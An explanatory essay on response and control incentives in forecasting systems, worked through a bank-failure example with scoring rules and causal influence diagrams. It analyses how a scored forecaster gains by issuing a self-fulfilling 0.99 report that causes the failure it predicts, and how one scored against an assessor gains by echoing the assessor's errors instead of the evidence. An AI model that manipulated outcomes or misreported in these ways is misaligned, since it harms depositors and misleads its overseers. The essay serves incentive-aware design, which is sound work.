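# Response incentives and control incentives in forecasting systems

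## Forecasts, scores and causal influence diagrams

A forecaster is a system that answers a question about an uncertain event and is scored once the result is known. The score gives it a reason to base its answer on the evidence, which researchers call a response incentive. If people read the answer and act on it, the score may also give the forecaster a reason to change the result, which researchers call a control incentive. Designers usually want answers that depend on the evidence but aren't chosen to change the result. Causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect that mark decisions and goals, offer a way to check whether a design rewards such answers.

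### A bank that may fail

For example, a forecaster might have to give the probability that a bank will fail within the year. The bank is either sound or weak, with equal probability, and the forecaster observes which. If nobody reads the forecast, a sound bank fails with probability 0.1 and a weak one with probability 0.4. If a newspaper publishes a forecast of 0.9 or more, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99, whether it is sound or weak. Publishing a forecast below 0.9 leaves the original probabilities unchanged.

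Reports come in hundredths, from 0.00 to 1.00. The penalty is the squared difference between the report and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. A report of 0.40 receives a penalty of 0.36 if the bank fails and 0.16 if it survives.

### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

The squared penalty comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that a badly chosen score leads forecasters to "hedge", that is, to state something other than what they think will happen because it scores better. Brier wanted a score that could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and proposed squared error for forecasts stated as probabilities. (Brier's version adds up the squares for "rain" and for "no rain", so it is exactly twice the penalty in the bank example.)

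To see why squared error works, write p for the probability that the bank fails and q for the report. With probability p the penalty is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q². The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p. For a weak bank whose forecast nobody reads, p is 0.4. The expected penalty is 0.24 for a report of 0.40, 0.25 for a report of 0.30 or 0.50, and 0.49 for a report of 0.90. For a sound bank, the best report is 0.10, with an expected penalty of 0.09. The penalty that remains at the best report, p(1 − p), comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no report can lower it.

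Not every reasonable-looking penalty works this way. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and result instead of its square, a report of 0.40 for the weak bank would incur an average penalty of 0.48, while a report of 0.00 would incur only 0.40. A forecaster that minimised its average penalty would therefore report that the weak bank was perfectly safe.

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives this standard definition. Some sources state it for a reward to maximise and others, such as *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), for a penalty to minimise, but only the sign differs. The squared penalty is strictly proper, and so is the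 logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The logarithmic score matters for AI because, with the sign reversed, it is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models, as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a further use, training a classifier so that its stated confidence equals its chance of being right.

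Properness guarantees only honesty. A forecaster that could not tell sound banks from weak ones would do best to report 0.25, the average failure rate, for every bank, and that report would also be honest. Brier made the same point about rain. If it rains on three occasions out of ten and the forecaster cannot tell them apart from the others, the best policy is to say 0.3 every time.

### When the forecast moves the outcome

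The calculation above assumed that the report does not affect p. Most of the literature on scoring rules makes this assumption without comment. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that McCarthy (1956) states it explicitly: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (the principal is whoever pays for the forecast). Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, faults the standard model of yes-or-no forecasting for leaving out the effect of predictions on the probabilities they describe. Predictions that have such an effect are called *performative*.

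Publication breaks the assumption for the bank. Let f(q) be the probability of failure once the newspaper has printed q. For a weak bank f(q) is 0.4 up to a report of 0.89 and 0.99 from 0.90 upwards. The expected penalty becomes

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The second term is no longer constant and now varies with the report. The proof that honest reporting is best therefore fails, because it requires that term to be constant.

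Honesty is hard to define here. An honest report is usually taken to be a fixed point, a figure q with f(q) = q, which the forecaster still believes after issuing it, but there may be several fixed points or none. A published forecast has two fixed points for the weak bank, 0.40 and 0.99, and two for the sound bank, 0.10 and 0.99. Oesterheld and colleagues use a different bank run example, with a smooth curve in place of the jump, and find three, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of Covid-19 cases that has none. Any figure above one half leads the authorities to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low, while any lower figure leads them to do nothing, and cases rise, so whatever the forecaster reports is wrong.

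The report of 0.99 is a self-fulfilling forecast, one that helps to bring about what it predicts. The sociologist Merton (1948) coined the phrase in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and also used a bank as an example. His Last National Bank is solvent until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins it. Merton noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit. Oesterheld and colleagues apply the word "self-fulfilling" to every fixed point, including a report of 0.10 on the sound bank, but that report does not cause failures; the bank would have failed just as often had the newspaper printed nothing. The narrower sense, in which the forecast helps to cause the outcome, fits the cases that worry people.

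A track record does little to show whether a forecaster predicted outcomes or caused them. If a forecaster reports a 0.99 probability of failure for each of a hundred sound banks and the newspaper prints every report, about ninety-nine of the banks will fail, and the forecaster will look superb. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes a counterfactual test, which is to change the belief, hold the rest of the situation fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of those involved mistake the causal order and think the belief merely reflected the facts. The forecaster's score is the same whether or not anyone makes this mistake.

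Real banks survive runs more often than the bank in the example. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Most of those runs did not end in failure. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of runs ended in failure, while the strongest tenth seldom failed. In the 53 runs that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion, the failure rate was 11%. The example's figure of 0.99 for a sound bank is therefore much too high for real banks, and a realistic figure would give the sound bank a good chance of surviving. The example only needs a published forecast to be able to raise the probability of failure, and the high figure keeps the arithmetic short.

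### Drawing the forecaster's situation

Biggs's test is a causal question, and people use causal influence diagrams to ask such questions about a system with a goal. A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows where following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects.

Nodes come in three kinds. A *chance node* is a variable that the world determines, such as the bank's condition C, the evidence E that the forecaster observes, or the outcome Y. The *decision node* D is the report. The *utility node* U is the score, here the negative of the penalty, so that higher is better.

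An arrow into the decision node is called an *information link* because it shows what the forecaster knows when it reports. There is an information link from E to D but none from C to D, so the forecaster learns about the bank's condition only through the evidence. In the bank example the evidence is perfect, but the graph would be the same if the evidence were misleading half the time.

Most of what follows needs only two diagrams. In the *unread diagram*, arrows run from C to E and from C to Y, since the bank's condition affects both the evidence and the outcome. Another arrow runs from E to D, and arrows run from D and Y to U, since the score compares the report with the outcome. The *published diagram* has the same arrows plus a node R for the readers' reaction, with an arrow from D to R and another from R to Y.

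A *directed path* is a route that follows the arrows. In both diagrams, the bank's condition affects the score through the forecaster's answer, along the directed path C → E → D → U, and through events, along C → Y → U. Only the published diagram contains the path D → R → Y → U. A designer knows the arrows into D and U for certain, having built the system that way, but the arrows through R are a claim about depositors and can be wrong.

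### Where the diagrams come from

Influence diagrams began in decision analysis, which helps people and organisations choose under uncertainty. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates their invention to the mid-1970s and describes them as a replacement for unwieldy decision trees. *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) puts the first use in 1973, in a study of political conflict in the Persian Gulf, a region with too many possible scenarios for a decision tree. The study was meant to measure the value of the Defense Intelligence Agency's information.

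An arrow between two chance nodes in those early diagrams could represent just a correlation, not a cause, and an analyst could often reverse it and adjust the probabilities to match. For the bank, an arrow from E to C would describe the correlation between evidence and condition as well as the arrow from C to E does, but using it to predict the effect of tampering with the evidence would give a badly wrong answer. Judea Pearl's causal models added a rule for computing the effect of forcing a variable to take some value. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, worked out what form an influence diagram must take to match Pearl's account.

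Decision analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used them to predict what an AI system would do if it were good at pursuing its objective. One of the paper's applications is a question-answering system whose forecast of a company's bankruptcy scares off investors and so comes true. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) then gave the formal definitions of the response incentive and the instrumental control incentive that later work uses.

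### From the graph to a model

A diagram shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. A *structural causal influence model* adds the information needed for calculations. It includes a diagram, a finite set of possible values for each node, and a function for every node except the decision node. Each function determines its node's value from the node's parents and a random input specific to that node. The model also specifies probabilities for these inputs, which must be independent of each other. The bank example uses reports in hundredths to keep the number of possible values finite, and the whole model fits in a table.

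| Node | Kind | Possible values | How the value arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, condition | chance | sound, weak | a fair coin |
| E, evidence | chance | sound, weak | copies C |
| D, report | decision | 0.00, 0.01, … 1.00 | left open |
| R, readers (published diagram only) | chance | stay, flee | flee if D is 0.90 or more |
| Y, outcome | chance | 0 (survives), 1 (fails) | draw a whole number from 1 to 100; the bank fails if the number is at most 10 (sound), 40 (weak) or 99 (depositors flee) |
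| U, score | utility | between −1 and 0 | −(D − Y)² |

A *policy* fills the gap at D by assigning a report to each possible observation. With two values of the evidence and 101 possible reports, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 policies, not counting those that randomise. One of them reports 0.10 when the evidence is "sound" and 0.40 when it is "weak". A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected score. Choosing a policy gives every node a function, which makes the model an ordinary causal model in Pearl's sense.

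An *intervention* replaces a node's function with a fixed value and leaves all the other functions unchanged. Forcing the report to be 0.95 is written do(D = 0.95). Suppose the bank is sound and the number drawn is 25. Under the policy just described, the forecaster reports 0.10 and the bank survives, since 25 is more than 10. If the report is forced to 0.95 with the same draw, the bank still survives in the unread diagram. In the published diagram, the depositors flee and the bank fails, since 25 is less than 99. This is Biggs's test carried out on paper. The randomness is put into separate inputs so that the test can compare the same bank under two different reports.

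Forcing a value is different from observing it. A forecaster that sees "weak" in the evidence should put the probability of failure at 0.4. If somebody forges the evidence so that it always reads "weak", and nobody reads the forecast, banks still fail at the average rate of 0.25. Heckerman and Shachter caution that an action meant to change one variable may also affect others directly. Their example is a gift of stolen money, which makes a person wealthier but may also make that person unhappy for reasons other than wealth. Similarly, embezzling a bank's funds in full view of the depositors would weaken the bank, but it would act on R as well as on C.

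### Which variables carry information about which

The criteria for incentives depend on whether an observation can give the forecaster useful information about its score. A rule called *d-separation* determines this from the arrows alone. To apply it, we check every path between two nodes, this time ignoring which way the arrows point. Three patterns determine whether a path is open or blocked, given the variables whose values are already known.

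In a *chain*, such as C → E → D, information flows between the two ends unless the middle node is known. If the policy uses the evidence, a reader can learn something about the bank's condition from the report, unless they have already seen the evidence.

A *fork* has a common cause in the middle, as in E ← C → Y. Seeing "weak" raises the probability of failure from 0.25 to 0.4 because the evidence and the failure both depend on the bank's condition, not because the evidence makes the bank fail. Knowing the middle node blocks the path here too.

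A *collider* works the other way round. In the published diagram, the path R → Y ← C has a collider at the outcome, Y, and is blocked until somebody learns the value of Y or of something downstream of it. Suppose the newspaper ignores the evidence and prints 0.95 or 0.05 on the toss of a coin. Whether depositors flee is then unrelated to the bank's condition. But once the bank is known to have failed, the two become linked. If depositors stayed, the bank was weak with probability 0.8, because weak banks left alone fail four times as often as sound ones, whereas if depositors fled, the probability remains 0.5.

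Two nodes are d-separated, given what is known, if every path between them is blocked. The variables are then independent, given the same knowledge, in every model with that graph. If some path is open, the variables depend on each other in at least one model with that graph, though in a particular model the effects may be absent or cancel out.

Likewise, a diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it. The published diagram would have the same arrows if a high forecast attracted a rescuer with fresh capital instead of driving the depositors out, but the forecast would then be self-defeating rather than self-fulfilling.

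## Response incentives: when a forecaster must use the evidence

When nobody reads the forecast, the bank forecaster does best to report 0.10 if the evidence is "sound" and 0.40 if it is "weak", for an average penalty of (0.09 + 0.24)/2 = 0.165. Without the evidence, its best report is 0.25 for every bank, with an average penalty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The evidence therefore lowers the average penalty by 0.0225 per forecast, which equals 0.15², the squared distance from 0.25 to each of the two better reports. Under the squared penalty, evidence lowers the average penalty by the variance it adds to the best reports, so evidence that never changes the best report doesn't lower the penalty at all.

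No policy can reach 0.165 without using the evidence. A response incentive is the general form of this fact.

### The definition

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define a variable X as having a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to X. A policy *responds* to X if some intervention on X would change its decision, here the report, in at least one situation. Formally, let ε be a complete setting of the model's random inputs, D(ε) the policy's report under that setting, and Dₓ(ε) its report with the same inputs after do(X = x). The policy responds to X if Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε) for at least one x and one ε.

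The evidence passes this test. If someone sets the evidence on a sound bank to "weak", the report rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Each report is the unique optimum for its evidence, so only one optimal policy needs checking.

The word "every" matters when several policies tie. Suppose the forecaster saw only the day of the week and had to report in tenths. The failure rate of 0.25 lies halfway between 0.2 and 0.3, and both reports have an expected penalty of 0.19. A policy that reports 0.2 on Mondays and 0.3 on other days is optimal, and it responds to the day. But a policy that always reports 0.2 is also optimal and ignores the day, so the day has no response incentive.

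Ties can also hide a response that the score does require. Suppose the forecaster receives two identical copies of the evidence. One optimal policy reads the first copy and ignores the second, and another does the reverse, so neither copy has a response incentive by itself. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, deals with such cases by defining the incentive for sets of variables. A set has a response incentive if, for every optimal policy, some joint change to its members would change the decision. The two copies together pass, because changing both at once changes the report whichever copy the policy reads. (Carey also allows *soft* interventions, which replace a variable's function with another function of the same inputs and not only with a constant.)

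### The policy comes first

The order of events is part of the definition. The forecaster first chooses its policy for the world as the model describes it, and then somebody changes the variable. In a blog post on incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues call such changes *post-policy interventions*, meaning that the agent cannot revise its policy in response.

In the earlier example, the forged evidence reads "weak" for every bank. A forecaster with a fixed policy still reports 0.40, and its average penalty rises to 0.21. If its policy were chosen again with the forgery taken into account, it would ignore the evidence and report 0.25, which would limit the average penalty to 0.1875.

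If the definition allowed that second choice, a forecast would respond to almost anything that affected the score, including future events. For example, a forecaster that knew someone would force the bank to fail would report 1.00. With the policy fixed, the report can change only if the forecaster's observations change.

Some work on AI systems focuses on a separate ability, adapting to a known change. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies. In their example, a weather-reporting system learns that the wind gauge at its station has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its score depends on the actual weather, a capable system stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from the other measurements or from how windy the place usually is. The system has changed its policy,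 which is more than responding in the sense used here.

### Finding response incentives in a graph

Everitt and colleagues prove that, for diagrams with one decision, the graph alone determines whether a response incentive on X is possible. This avoids having to check every optimal policy in every model, which would be impractical. Checking the graph takes three steps.

1. For each observation, find out whether it is d-separated from the score, given the report and all the other observations. If it is, the observation is *nonrequisite*. Otherwise it is *requisite*. (Only scores downstream of the decision count.)
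2. Delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations. The graph that remains is the *minimal reduction*.
3. Look for a directed path from X to D in the minimal reduction. The diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if there is one.

As an example, suppose the forecaster in the unread diagram also sees the winning lottery number, L, whose only arrow goes to D. Step 1 treats both the report and the evidence as known when it tests L. Knowing the report blocks the path L → D → U. It also opens the path L → D ← E ← C → Y → U, because the report is a collider there, but knowing the evidence blocks that path at E. No open path remains, so step 1 removes the link from L to D. The link from E stays because the evidence has a path to the score that avoids the report, E ← C → Y → U, and this path is open because the forecaster knows neither C nor Y.

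The minimal reduction therefore contains the path C → E → D, so the diagram admits response incentives on both the evidence and the bank's condition. Both exist in the bank model. The forecaster never observes the condition, but if a sound bank became weak before anyone gathered the evidence, the evidence would be "weak" and the report would rise from 0.10 to 0.40.

Whether an observation is requisite depends on what else the forecaster sees. If the forecaster could observe the bank's condition C directly, C would block the fork between the evidence E and Y, and the evidence would become nonrequisite. Some observations are useful only together. Suppose a clerk tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the words "sound" and "weak" in the evidence. The coin is unrelated to the bank, and the evidence is useless without it, but a forecaster that sees both can work out the bank's condition exactly. In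 the graph, the evidence is a collider between the coin and the condition, and observing it opens a path from the coin to the score. Step 1 therefore keeps both links.

### Why the check works

The criterion is *sound*, meaning that if step 3 finds no path, no model with that graph has a response incentive on X. The proof starts from any optimal policy and builds another that ignores the nonrequisite observations. To ignore the lottery number, for example, we pick a number that can occur, say 17, and have the forecaster always act as the original policy would on seeing 17. Given the report and the requisite observations, the lottery number carries no information about the score, so the new policy scores as well as the old one. Under the new policy, a change in X can reach the report only along a directed path in the minimal reduction. If there is no such path, the new policy is optimal and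 does not respond to X, which rules out the incentive.

Step 2 can safely delete all the nonrequisite observations together, even though step 1 tests each one given all the others. Everitt and colleagues prove that observations which pass the d-separation test one at a time also pass it jointly. If there are two identical copies of the evidence, each adds nothing given the other, but deleting both would lose the evidence. Step 1 classes both as requisite, because each has an open path to the score through the bank's condition, so step 2 keeps them.

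*Completeness* is the converse claim that if step 3 finds a path, at least one model with that graph has a response incentive on X. The proof constructs such a model. In the simplest case, a hidden coin S is +1 or −1, and the utility is S × D, so the decision D has to match the coin. The agent observes W = X × S, where X is normally 1. Copying W always gives a utility of 1, which is the maximum. If somebody sets X to 0, W is 0 whatever the coin shows, so a decision based on W matches the coin only by luck. The average utility falls from 1 to 0, so the decision must have changed in at least one situation. This holds for every optimal policy. For graphs where the path from W to the score passes through colliders, the proof adds observations that show only whether two hidden coins agree, much like the clerk's evidence.

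Completeness guarantees only that at least one such model exists. If sound banks failed with probability 0.249 and weak ones with probability 0.251, the unread diagram would be unchanged, but the best report in hundredths would be 0.25 for both, so the evidence would have no response incentive. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as both Everitt and colleagues and Carey acknowledge.

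### Response, usefulness and correlation

Decision analysts had older terms for the usefulness of information. An observation is *material* if removing its information link lowers the best expected score any policy can reach. The evidence is material because the lowest achievable average penalty rises by 0.0225 without it. *Value of information* extends the idea to variables the forecaster does not observe. We add an information link from such a variable to the decision and check whether it is material in the new model.

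A variable can be worth knowing without having a response incentive, and vice versa. All four combinations of these two properties occur in the unread bank model once it includes the lottery number.

| Variable | Fall in average penalty from observing it | Response incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence E | 0.0225 | yes |
| Condition C | 0, because the evidence already reveals it | yes |
| Outcome Y | 0.165, because the forecaster could report 0 or 1 and be right every time | no |
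| Lottery number L | 0 | no |

The outcome is the variable most worth knowing in advance, but no directed path leads from it to the report. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Knowing the altitude would be valuable to the pilot, who nevertheless has no means of responding to it. (If the newspaper printed the forecast, the outcome would be downstream of the report. A link from Y back to D would then create a cycle, so value of information would have no definition for Y.)

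Carey describes materiality as a special case of a response incentive, and the two usually go together. The clerk's coin is an exception because it is material, but the optimal policy does not respond to it. The forecaster needs the coin to decode the evidence. But if somebody turns the coin over before the clerk writes anything, the word in the evidence flips too, so the forecaster still decodes it correctly and the report stays the same.

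Correlation is easier to confuse with response, because a good forecast correlates with the event it predicts. In the unread model, the average report is 0.34 for banks that go on to fail and 0.22 for banks that survive. But if a regulator closed a sound bank at the end of the year, the report from the start of the year would still be 0.10. The forecast and the failure are correlated because both depend on the bank's condition. In the blog post, Everitt and colleagues make the same point with the example of a man who waters his lawn according to the weather forecast. His decision responds to the forecast, and through it to the weather, but it cannot respond to how green the grass will be.

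For this reason, identifying a response incentive requires a diagram with causal arrows, although assessing materiality or value of information does not. If the arrow ran from the evidence to the condition, as early influence diagrams allowed, the evidence would still be worth 0.0225. But the diagram would have no directed path from the condition to the report, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the forecast could not respond to a change in the bank's condition.

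### Responses that nobody wants

So far, responding has looked like a virtue. For some variables it plainly is one. People want a system to respond to a command to shut down, and Carey treats this as part of obedience. (Even there the incentive is not sufficient, since a system that did the opposite of every command would also be responding to it.)

Other responses are unwelcome, as in an example where Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions that do not treat applicants differently because of race or gender. In the example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The model's inputs are gender and high school, and it is scored on accuracy.

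In step 1, gender is nonrequisite and high school is requisite. The minimal reduction therefore keeps the path from race through high school to the predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the predictor.

Response incentives bear on *counterfactual fairness*, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy meets it if changing an applicant's race, and letting that change work through the causal model, would leave the probability of every possible decision the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate the standard exactly when race has a response incentive. If race has no response incentive, some optimal policy does not respond to race, and that policy is fair. Conversely, suppose some optimal policy is fair. It may still randomise, so that a change of race alters an individual decision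 without altering the probabilities. But we can replace it with a policy that always picks the lowest grade the original might have given in the same situation. The replacement is still optimal and never responds to race, so race has no response incentive.

The theorem distinguishes unfairness that is necessary for the best score from unfairness that is only possible. A badly trained predictor might use gender because it has access to it, but this would not improve its score. With race, the score may make every optimal predictor unfair.

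The university could withhold the high school from the predictor, which removes the path from race. Predictions may become less accurate, just as the bank forecaster loses 0.0225 without its evidence. Withholding the school also makes race potentially useful to the predictor, because race now carries information about education that the predictor lacks. If some other feature turned out to reveal race, the predictor would have an incentive to use it. In the original design, race had no value of information because the school already provided everything relevant. An auditor who checked only whether knowing an applicant's race would improve the predictions would therefore object to withholding the school and approve the original design, even though only the original rewards unfairness.

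People who agree on the causal diagram can still disagree about whether a response to race through a legitimate feature is unfair. Carey and colleagues discuss a car-accident predictor in which race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents get recorded. Critics of counterfactual fairness could argue that address is reasonable to consider when estimating accident risk. One remedy is to count only effects along paths that someone has judged unfair. Another is to object only when the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information, and the accident predictor would be acceptable under that rule.

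A forecaster can also have an incentive to respond to what its grader believes. Friedl and colleagues study systems that answer questions about facts their developers cannot observe. The developers cannot score answers directly against these facts, so they have to reward answers that look right to them.

Suppose the bank forecaster's developers cannot wait a year for the outcome, so they compare each report with an assessor's estimate. The assessor sees only the bank's credit rating, and estimates 0.10 if it is good and 0.40 if it is bad. The forecaster sees both the rating and the evidence. Given the rating, the evidence is now d-separated from the score, so step 2 deletes the link from the evidence but keeps the one from the rating. If a weak bank has a good rating, the honest report of 0.40 incurs a penalty of 0.09, while a report of 0.10 incurs none.

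As long as the ratings are accurate, a forecaster that follows the evidence gets the same score as one that imitates the assessor. The rating and the evidence carry the same information, so an optimal policy may use either. The two forecasters' predictions differ only when a rating is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove a related general result: no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

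The path from race through high school to the predicted grade has the same shape as the path from the bank's condition through the evidence to the report. The three-step check rightly treats them the same, because the difference between them is ethical. The designer has to judge separately from the diagram whether a response is desirable, considering the particular variable and sometimes the path by which it reaches the decision.

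## Control incentives: when a forecaster gains by changing the outcome

For a sound bank, the published report that scores best is the self-fulfilling 0.99. Its expected penalty is 0.0099, compared with 0.09 for the honest report of 0.10. A report affects the score both by influencing depositors and by being compared with the result, so the difference in penalties doesn't show how much the forecaster gains from the bank's failure. The definition of a control incentive separates these two effects.

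### Changing only the outcome

In the earlier example, the sound bank with a draw of 25 survives a published report of 0.10 but fails if the report starts a run. Let Y_d be the outcome that the same draw would produce if the report were d. If the newspaper prints 0.99, the actual outcome Y is 1 and Y_0.10 is 0.

We can now compute the score using that other outcome and the original report. The report is still 0.99, but the bank survives, so the penalty is 0.99² = 0.9801. We write this score as U_{Y_d}, meaning the score if the outcome took the value it would have had under d while everything else stayed the same. An expression like this, with one hypothetical inside another, is a *nested counterfactual*.

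On draws 1 to 10, a sound bank fails under either report, and the penalty is 0.0001. On draws 11 to 99, the substitution turns a failure into a survival and raises the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.9801. On a draw of 100, the bank survives under either report, and the penalty is 0.9801. The expected penalty is the average over all draws, 0.10 × 0.0001 + 0.90 × 0.9801, or about 0.882, compared with 0.0099 without the substitution.

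In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X by this comparison. There is one, given what the agent has observed, if every optimal policy satisfies

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

In an earlier version, Carey and colleagues state explicitly that the inequality only has to hold for some alternative decision d. This matters for the bank because using the outcome that follows a report of 0.95 would change nothing, since the depositors flee at 0.95 too.

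For a sound bank, the only optimal report is 0.99. The forecaster has a control incentive on the outcome because the expected penalty would change if the report stayed at 0.99 but the outcome were generated as if the report had been 0.10. The forecaster also has a control incentive for a weak bank. If the report stays at 0.99 but the outcome is generated as if the report had been 0.40, the expected penalty rises from 0.0099 to about 0.588.

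Carey and colleagues introduce the nested counterfactual with a lecturer who can put a lecture online. Doing so may affect test results directly, and it also affects attendance. To isolate the effect of attendance, we imagine that the lecture is held in the room as usual but has the attendance it would have had online, and ask how the students would do in the test. Statisticians call the difference between these results and those of the usual lecture a *natural indirect effect*, the part of a decision's effect that passes through one intermediate variable.

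### Two copies of the report

In their blog post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues illustrate the same test by imagining the agent's decision split into two copies. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other has all the decision's remaining effects. The agent has a control incentive on that variable if changing the first copy changes the agent's utility.

In the bank example, one copy of the report goes to the newspaper and the other goes to the scorer in a sealed envelope. In reality the two copies must agree, but in the test they can differ. The expected penalties for a sound bank are as follows.

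| | 0.99 in the envelope | 0.10 in the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| **0.99 in the newspaper** | 0.0099 | 0.802 |
| **0.10 in the newspaper** | 0.882 | 0.09 |

The left-hand column shows the control incentive. With 0.99 in the envelope, changing the newspaper's copy from 0.99 to 0.10 raises the penalty from 0.0099 to 0.882. If nobody read the newspaper, the printed figure would not affect the penalty, and the forecaster would have no control incentive on the outcome.

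### Finding control incentives in a graph

A control incentive is easier to find in a graph than a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Checking for this path doesn't require d-separation, because influence only follows the arrows, whereas information can also flow against them, as when a symptom is evidence of its cause.

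To prove soundness, suppose the diagram has no directed path from the report through X to the score. Then it lacks either a directed path from the report to X or one from X to the score. In the first case, X has the same value under every report, so substituting its value under another report changes nothing. In the second, the substitution may change X but cannot change the score. The two expectations are therefore equal for every policy in every model with that graph.

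The completeness proof uses a model in which each node on the path copies the node before it. The score then equals the decision, which is 0 or 1, so the only optimal decision is 1. Giving X the value it would have had under a decision of 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

In the diagram for a published report, the path D → R → Y → U admits control incentives on the readers' reaction (R), the outcome (Y) and the score (U). The incentive on the score is possible for any forecaster whose report affects its score. In the diagram for an unread report, the only path from the report is D → U, so the diagram admits a control incentive only on the score. Neither diagram admits one on the bank's condition or the evidence, because no path leads from the report to either of them.

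The path criterion also applies to training methods. The method in *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, without credit for later rewards. The paper uses the criterion to prove that this agent has a control incentive on the state its action produces and on that step's reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which aims for total reward over many steps, has control incentives on all of them.

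The absence of a path from a variable to the score can be falsely reassuring if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose the scorer compares the report with whether depositors ran, not with whether the bank failed, and suppose depositors run one time in ten even when the forecast is low. No path now leads from the bank's failure to the score, so the diagram rules out a control incentive on failure. But the best report is 1.00, because it causes a run every time and so has a penalty of zero, and the run still ruins the bank. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that the absence of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if other variables act as its proxies.

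### Value of control

A forecaster whose answers nobody reads would still score better if it could decide which banks fail. Decision analysts call this *value of control* and have used the idea since the 1980s. To measure a variable's value of control, we let the forecaster choose both its policy and a new function for the variable, with the same inputs as the old one. If the best expected score goes up, the variable has positive value of control.

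In the unread model, the lowest average penalty is 0.165. A forecaster that could make every bank fail would report 1.00 each time and reduce its penalty to zero, so the outcome has a value of control of 0.165. If the forecaster could instead make every bank sound, it would always report 0.10 and reduce its average penalty to 0.09, so the bank's condition has a value of control of 0.075. Controlling the evidence has no value here because the evidence is already perfect, but if it were sometimes wrong, the forecaster would gain by making it more accurate.

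Everitt and colleagues also give a graphical criterion: a diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if it has a directed path from X to the score after we delete the information links from nonrequisite observations. The path doesn't have to start at the decision but may pass through it, as in C → E → D → U.

The control incentive has been presented as a refinement of value of control, limited to variables that the agent can influence. This is right for diagrams, since any path from the decision through X to the score includes a path from X to the score. Individual models can be exceptions, and the published bank is nearly one. Its forecaster has a penalty of only 0.0099, so it could gain no more than that from full control over the outcome. If a run ruined the bank every time, the forecaster would report 1.00 and have no penalty, so the value of control would be zero. The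 control incentive would remain, because replacing the outcome with the one that a report of 0.10 would produce, while the actual report stays at 1.00, would raise the penalty to 0.90.

Value of control is thus a poor measure of how much a forecaster can gain by using the influence it already has. It measures the gain from additional influence, which may be very small for a forecaster that already has a lot.

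### How the terms changed

The terminology changed between the early papers, which can make them seem to disagree. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt and colleagues defined an "intervention incentive" as positive value of control. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that this definition covers events an agent has no way to bring about. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. They introduced the control incentive to describe what shapes an agent's decisions. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which combined the two earlier papers, kept both ideas but called the older one "value of control" again and the newer one an "instrumental control incentive".

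The difference is clearest when nobody reads the answer. The 2019 paper examines a question-answering system that is rewarded only for unread answers, and concludes that the incentive to influence the world "remains" but that the system has no way to act on it. In the later terms, the system has no control incentive on the state of the world, though the world still has value of control for it. Both descriptions are correct, and both imply the same behavior if the diagram is right.

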